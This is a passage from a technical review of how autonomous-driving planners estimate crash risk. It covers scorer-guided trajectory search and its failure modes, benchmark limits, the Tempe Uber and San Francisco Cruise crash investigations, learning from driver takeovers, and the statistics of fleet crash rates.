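A second scorer removes most of it. Rao and colleagues allowed a replacement only if DrivoR's scorer predicted a gain and the scorer of another planner, ChainFlow, predicted no loss. They then ranked the candidates by the smaller of the two predicted gains. With the same number of replacements, the chosen plans scored 1.45 to 2.34 points higher than with one scorer. A worse plan now replaces the original only if both scorers overrate it, which is less likely if their errors differ. Even with two scorers, adding the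 960 variations to the candidate pool changed the result by only −0.17 to +0.36 points.

The complete DriveTTO method starts from the trajectory that ChainFlow would drive, shifts its end point, adjusts its shape and timing, and blends the best results. It uses a single scorer to accept early changes, but a later change replaces the current plan only if both scorers predict an improvement. The method's control adjustments can move the path by at most 0.8 m.

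The next table gives the number of failures (plans that scored zero) among 12,146 scenes, averaged over three runs. The simpler search in the second row perturbs only the vehicle's controls.

| Search | Average score | Failures repaired | New failures | Failures left | Scenes that lose over 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.88 | 0 | 0 | 198 | 0 |
| Simpler search | 95.10 | 16.7 | 1.3 | 182.7 | 11 |
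| DriveTTO | 95.51 | 101.7 | 41.0 | 137.3 | 118 |
| DriveTTO with an early check | 95.39 | 51.7 | 16.3 | 162.7 | 52 |
| DriveTTO with a final check | 95.06 | 10.7 | 3.3 | 190.7 | 21 |

DriveTTO repairs half of the original failures but creates two new ones for every five it repairs. In the 118 scenes with large losses, the search replaced good plans, which averaged 92.5, with bad ones that averaged 40.5. The simpler search repairs far fewer failures but creates only one for about every 12 it repairs.

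In the last two rows, the changed plan must also pass a comparison with the original under both scorers, either after the first changes or at the end. Both versions create fewer failures but also repair fewer, so the extra check rejects good changes along with bad ones. DriveTTO without the check is the better choice if only the average matters, but a developer who has to explain why a car left the road when its original plan was fine might prefer to include the check.

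The average gain weakens the broader claim that searching against a fixed scorer must make driving worse. A version of DriveTTO with only one scorer also improved all six planners, even though the same scorer had chosen badly from the enlarged pools. This version searches close to the planner's own proposals, and most of its gain comes from choosing again among those proposals rather than from the search. For ZTRS, choosing again among the original 64 proposals raised the score from 87.13 to 90.56, and the search added another 0.46. On the other planners for which Rao and colleagues report the two steps separately, the search added 0.19 to 0.55 points.

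DriveTTO's settings were selected on scenes used for the evaluation, so the gains may be smaller on new recordings. The full search takes a median of 1.31 seconds, during which a car at 15 m/s travels almost 20 m.

### Disturbing the risk information

*RiskWorld* (Zeng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a planner uses the risk information it receives. RiskWorld draws a map of risk around the ego vehicle, with high values near road edges, other road users and the places where those users are heading. A network combines this map with camera features to forecast which areas will be occupied over the next three seconds. It uses the same forecast for all 12 candidate trajectories, so the predicted motion of other road users does not depend on what the ego vehicle does.

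RiskWorld then restricts how the forecast can change the decision. It first chooses a trajectory from the current state of the scene. For each candidate and time step, it compares the forecast with a copy of the present scene in which nothing moves, and computes

$$p=\sigma(c+b),\qquad b\ge 0.$$

Here $c$ is the original collision score as log-odds, and $b$ is a correction that is positive only if the forecast puts more occupied space under the car than the unmoving copy does. The forecast can therefore raise a candidate's risk but never lower it. RiskWorld switches to another trajectory only if the first choice's risk has risen enough and the alternative is no worse on any risk measure, clearly better on at least one, and not much further from the expected human path.

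In the main test, Zeng and colleagues ran the trained system with altered risk features, either setting them all to zero or swapping them between scenes. They left the weights, images and candidate trajectories unchanged. The collision rates below are averages over horizons of one, two and three seconds on nuScenes recordings.

| Risk features | Collision rate | Average distance from the human path |
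|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.09% | 0.40 m |
| Set to zero | 0.28% | 0.63 m |
| Taken from another scene | 0.27% | 0.49 m |

The collision rate triples in both cases. Exchanging the features is the better test because the values still look like real risk features but no longer match the scene. RiskWorld evidently needs features that match the scene, not just plausible ones.

However, removing features from a trained network can overstate their benefit, because a network trained without them might have learned to manage. When Rao and colleagues blanked the video input of DriveSTA's finished scorer, the chosen score fell by 3.20 points on adjusted proposals. When they instead trained a version without the whole branch that carries video and motion history, the score was only 0.93 points lower. Zeng and colleagues do not report results for a version of RiskWorld trained without risk features,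 so the threefold increase probably overstates what the features contribute.

The forecast's estimated benefit is smaller in a comparison within RiskWorld. Without the forecast correction, the average collision rate rises from 0.09% to 0.12%, and the rate at three seconds rises from 0.14% to 0.17%. Across 5,119 plans of six steps each, the three-second rates correspond to about 43 and 52 colliding steps, and one bad plan can account for several of them. Zeng and colleagues give no confidence interval for this difference.

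RiskWorld also receives the annotated positions and past movements of other road users, which a real car would have to estimate from its sensors. Its three-second collision rate is lower than those of the 13 other entries in the comparison, but most of them use only cameras, so the ranking doesn't show that its way of choosing trajectories is better.

None of these tests measure whether selection favors trajectories that the scorer mistakenly rates too highly. Such errors probably have little effect in RiskWorld, which has only 12 fixed candidates and a rule that normally keeps the first choice. They could matter more if it used many more candidates. Adding candidates takes little extra time because they share a forecast. Once the images are processed, evaluating one candidate takes 44.2 ms and evaluating 24 takes 45.2 ms.

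### What a high score leaves out

A higher NAVSIM score doesn't mean safer driving. Yao and colleagues report that the human drivers in the test scenes score 94.8, while the strongest version of DriveSTA, which also trained on simulated scenes, scores 95.6. The human drivers have a perfect 100 for avoiding collisions and for staying on the drivable area. DriveSTA averages 99.3 and 99.1, which means it sometimes hits things or leaves the road, but it scores higher on progress, with 93.4 against 87.5.

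The same rules produce the training labels and the final ratings, so a scorer that learns a flaw in the rules earns points for it. For example, the collision term counts only collisions that the ego vehicle causes. If the ego vehicle brakes sharply in front of another car and that car hits it, the plan may still receive full marks. Crashes of this kind became more common when Hiratsuka and colleagues added an emergency brake. The ratings also assume that other road users don't react to the ego vehicle.

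Two harder tests relax that assumption. Navhard, part of the newer version of NAVSIM, adds rendered scenes that continue from positions the recorded car never reached, with traffic that reacts. A version of DriveSTA trained only on real scenes scored 99.2 for avoiding collisions in the original scenes and 89.7 in the continuations. When simulated scenes were added to the training data, the score in the continuations rose to 94.4.

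In HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator, the collision score of DriveSTA's strongest version averages 74.8 overall and 93.4 on the easiest episodes. These scores are not directly comparable with the 99.3 on recorded scenes, because HUGSIM averages over every step of a longer drive and includes deliberately difficult traffic.

In HUGSIM, adjusting and rescoring the proposals still raised this version's average score, which combines route completion and driving quality, from 44.0 to 46.7. But on the most extreme episodes, the score fell from 30.3 to 27.3. These results come from a single run of 345 episodes, and HUGSIM's ratings also come from rules.

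## Evidence from vehicles on public roads

Companies rarely publish what their software computed before a crash on a public road, but documents on two crashes, in Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023, describe how the software assessed danger and what the car did. In both cases, hand-set rules turned that assessment into a response.

### Tempe: a pedestrian with no motion history

On the evening of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 20 m/s (45 mph) with a test operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the car's logs, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the collision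 in detail.

The system sorted each detected object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along the lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the system treated it as stationary. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the car changed its plan. These are rules, but it is unclear from the description whether the classifier was learned.

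Whenever an object's class changed, the system discarded its earlier positions.

| Time before impact | Class | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | vehicle | none | none |
| 5.2 s | other | stationary | none |
| 4.2 s | vehicle | stationary | none |
| 3.9 s | vehicle | along the next lane | none |
| 3.8–2.7 s | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the next lane | none |
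| 2.6 s | bicycle | stationary | none |
| 2.5 s | bicycle | along the next lane | none |
| 1.5 s | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane | plans to steer around |
| 1.2 s | bicycle | in the car's lane | recognises an emergency, suppresses braking |
| 0.2 s | bicycle | in the car's lane | sounds an alert, plans to slow gradually |

The sensors detected the woman more than five seconds before the impact, so the system missed the danger at the prediction step. Her steady movement towards the car's lane was the main sign of danger, but the system discarded its record of that movement each time it changed her classification. It never classified her as a pedestrian. If it had done so throughout, it might have predicted from her observed speed that she would cross.

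Because the prediction came late, the car no longer had enough room to stop within the system's braking limit of 7 m/s². At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 m away, and steady braking at 2.7 m/s² would have stopped it in time. At 2.6 seconds, it was about 50 m away, based on the logged speeds, and stopping required 4 m/s². By the time the system recognised the emergency, about 22 m remained and stopping required 8.4 m/s².

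### A delay to suppress false alarms

The system defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. When it detected one, it suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it verified the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the investigators that it had introduced this delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when the delay began. In Tempe, the car covered about 19 of the remaining 22 m during the delay.

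After the delay, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed only if this would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. The rule ignored severity, so the system braked less hard when it predicted that a crash was unavoidable than when it could still prevent one. Braking at 7 m/s² from the moment of recognition would have reduced the impact speed from about 17 m/s to about 8 m/s if the brakes had acted at once. With the system's limit on how quickly braking could increase, the impact speed would still have been about 15 m/s, so removing the delay alone would have helped little.

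The SUV also had a factory-fitted emergency brake, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated how this brake would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. It started braking 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact. In 17 variations, the SUV slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 4.5 m/s.

In simulation, Volvo's brake reacted only 0.2 seconds before Uber's system recognised the emergency, which suggests that the response mattered at least as much as the recognition at that point. But the simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed, so the real brake might have done worse.

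Whether a one-second delay was justified to reduce false alarms depends on how often they occurred and whether the operator was ready to act. Needless hard braking can cause rear-end collisions, as the simulations showed. In this case, the operator was looking down from six seconds until about one second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as one of the contributing factors.

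Uber later changed the system so that it keeps an object's motion history when the object's classification changes, and brakes as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only make a crash less severe. Uber also made Volvo's emergency braking available during automated driving.

### San Francisco: a frontal impact classified as a side impact

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped briefly and then dragged her about 6 m (20 feet). Cruise (2024) released a technical review by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had hired, and a law firm's report on Cruise's dealings with regulators.

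Exponent relied on data from Cruise. Koopman (2024), who used these documents to analyse the crash, describes the technical review as redacted. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's clients include Cruise and General Motors. The review is still unusually specific about what the software computed.

Cruise used a learned model to predict how other road users would move. The car correctly identified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle, a Nissan, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But when the software planned the car's path, it considered only whether either of them would cross that path, not what might happen if they hit each other. The usual formula for combining collision probabilities also omits this risk if the forecasts it uses don't include collisions between other road users.

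The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. She landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the second impact. The car began to brake 0.25 seconds before that impact and slowed only from 8.5 to 8.3 m/s.

Exponent calculates that the car could have avoided her completely if it had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact. But it also concludes that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the first impact. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, because a system that requested braking within two seconds of the first impact would have done so in time. Exponent's conclusion about human drivers is easier to accept, because it estimates that a driver needs two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and then more than a second to stop.

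The second misjudgment came after the impact. A separate subsystem detects collisions by comparing sensor readings with a threshold that varies with the data. It then chooses a response according to what the car hit, which part of the car was struck and how severe the impact seems. The review describes this stage as a set of rules, some of whose inputs are redacted.

The subsystem located the impact using the object's tracked position just before contact. The pedestrian was lying on the ground, and the lidar sensors (which measure distance with lasers) could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the neighbouring lane. The tracked position was therefore wrong, and the subsystem classified a frontal impact as a side impact.

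After a side impact, the rules required the car to stop in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but an error in its map kept it from treating its position as a valid place to stop. It started moving again 1.8 seconds after contact and reached 3.4 m/s (7.7 mph) with the pedestrian underneath.

One rear wheel was turning differently from the others, and the accumulated difference triggered a safeguard against technical faults that brought the car to an immediate stop. The car came to rest 8.8 seconds after it had hit her. One of its cameras had shown her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them.

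Pulling out of traffic is often a sensible fallback after a collision, but it is extremely dangerous when someone is under the car. The type of impact was a poor substitute for estimating what would happen if the car moved forward. The subsystem needed the pedestrian's correct position. Classifying her better would not have helped, because the subsystem treated everything other than motor vehicles and large objects as a vulnerable road user.

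Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers all 950 driving systems with this subsystem. Cruise searched past driving data and ran simulations to find when the error could recur, and identified collisions with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. It estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. According to Cruise, a car with the updated software would have stayed where it was after the impact.

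The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, also investigated whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians in general, after two reported crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. Such reports can reveal a pattern of unsafe driving, but they don't show whether the software underestimated the risk or estimated it correctly and accepted too much of it.

### What a takeover reveals

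Developers can also train on takeovers, when a human driver takes control from the system. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trains a trajectory scorer on 11,162 recordings of takeovers in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Ten times a second, the cars' end-to-end planner proposes 32 trajectories, each six seconds long.

A takeover shows that a person intervened, not that a crash would have followed. If $T$ is a takeover and $D$ means that the plan would have ended in a crash without one, then

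$$P(T)=P(T\mid D)\,P(D)+P(T\mid \text{not } D)\,P(\text{not } D).$$

Suppose 20 of 100,000 plans would end in a crash. A driver takes over in 18 of those cases and in 0.2% of the safe ones, or about 200 more. Only 8% of takeovers then prevent a crash, so even an estimator that predicts takeovers perfectly would mostly raise false alarms about crashes. A more nervous driver who takes over in 0.4% of the safe cases would nearly double the number of takeovers, even though the plans would be no more dangerous.

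The reasons vary in the recordings used by Ren and colleagues. Navigation problems, such as missing a right turn, account for 35.8% of the issues, lane changes for 33.5% and obstacle avoidance for 22.3%. Some of the navigation and lane-change cases may have been dangerous too, but a missed turn often causes only a delay.

Takeovers can also miss real dangers, because drivers don't intervene when they fail to notice a danger. The Tempe operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact. If she had reacted slightly later, there would have been no takeover before a fatal crash. The NTSB describes long lapses of attention as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people come to trust a system and stop monitoring it. Fewer takeovers may therefore mean that the system has improved or that its drivers have become less attentive.

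Ren and colleagues acknowledge that drivers may intervene too late or unnecessarily, and try to allow for both. Their method gives the scorer alternatives to the recorded path. Five are copies of the driver's correction that start 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier. The others are the planner's 32 proposals and three randomly altered versions of each.

For every moment within six seconds before a takeover, they treat the recorded path as undesirable and add the loss

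$$\log\left(1+e^{\,s^*-\bar s}\right),\qquad \bar s=\log\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{s_i}\right),$$

where $s^*$ is the score of the recorded path and $s_1,\dots,s_n$ are the scores of the alternatives. Training lowers the recorded path's score relative to the alternatives without specifying which alternative is right. Another loss teaches the scorer to prefer the candidate closest to the recorded path, but it counts only a tenth as much before a takeover as elsewhere.

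The six-second rule is crude. A path that starts half a second before a takeover consists of half a second of automated driving and 5.5 seconds of the driver's correction, but the rule marks the whole path as undesirable, even if the correction was timely and good. It also marks the path as undesirable when the planner's driving was fine and the driver took over unnecessarily.

Ren and colleagues use the scorer to improve the planner's training examples rather than running it in the car. They replace the path recorded before a takeover only if an alternative scores clearly higher, which happened in about 34% of the cases they sampled. They then retrain the part of the planner that proposes and selects trajectories.

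The result was tested in simulation, on scenes reconstructed from takeover recordings held out of training. Success means passing automated checks, mainly for collisions with road users, obstacles and kerbs.

| Planner | Success in 587 scenes |
|---|---|
| Originally deployed | 70.87% |
| Trained to imitate the recorded paths | 75.30% |
| Trained directly to raise the scorer's output | 77.34% |
| Trained on paths the scorer selected | 81.60% |

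The gain over the deployed planner is 63 scenes, too many to attribute to chance. The gain over the planner trained directly on the scorer's output is 25 scenes and less certain. Ren and colleagues suggest that direct training may move the planner towards trajectories the scorer never learned to judge, which resembles what happened when planners searched harder against a fixed scorer. In a comparison on 594 scenes, success fell from 81.48% to 78.62% when each proposal had five randomly altered versions instead of three.

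These results show that takeover recordings can improve a planner despite their bias. They don't show that the scorer measures crash risk, because its output is a relative preference and nobody checked it against crash frequencies. The other road users in the test repeat their recorded movements regardless of what the planner does. Every test scene comes from a takeover recording, so the success rates don't show whether the retrained planner brakes more often in ordinary traffic.

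### Why fleet crash rates can't isolate the estimator

A company that reports fewer crashes per mile may have a better risk estimator, but many other things affect the same number. Counted per million miles, crashes from missed dangers and crashes during the fallback add up to

$$c=h\,[\,m\,k+(1-m)\,q\,]+f\,u.$$

Here $h$ is the number of dangerous plans per million miles, and $m$ is the share of them that the estimator misses. A missed dangerous plan leads to a crash with probability $k$, and a detected one with probability $q$. The estimator also raises $f$ false alarms per million miles, each of which causes a crash with probability $u$.

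The two invented fleets below have equally effective fallbacks, with $k=0.5$, $q=0.1$ and $u=0.001$.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plans per million miles | 10 | 5 |
| Share missed | 20% | 50% |
| False alarms per million miles | 200 | 500 |
| Crashes per million miles | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Fleet B's estimator is much worse by both measures, but its cars drive on easier roads or have a better planner, so the two fleets' crash rates are equal. Human supervision also hides the estimator's errors, because an attentive operator can prevent the crash that a missed danger would have caused.

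The types of crash are a little more informative than the total. The NTSB lists 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018, before the fatal crash in Tempe. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, including 25 rear-end crashes. Some of those may have followed needless braking and others may have been entirely the other driver's fault, but we can't tell which from the counts alone. The test car hit something in only two incidents, once a bent post and once a parked car, and neither incident pointed to the weakness that proved fatal in Tempe.

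Serious crashes are also too rare for precise comparisons. Cruise said the San Francisco crash was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in more than five million miles. With one event in five million miles, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from one per 200 million miles to one per 0.9 million miles.

Suppose the true rate is one per five million miles and a new estimator would halve it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, a company would need to drive roughly 235 million miles with each version while keeping everything else the same. Uber's changes after Tempe affected motion prediction, emergency braking and the factory-fitted safety system together, so no one could have told from a later fall in crashes which of them helped.

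A company could isolate the estimator's effect by randomly assigning two versions to otherwise identical cars on the same roads. Logs of every estimate, alarm and response would help explain any difference long before there were enough crashes to compare, but they wouldn't show what would have happened if the cars had followed the rejected plans.
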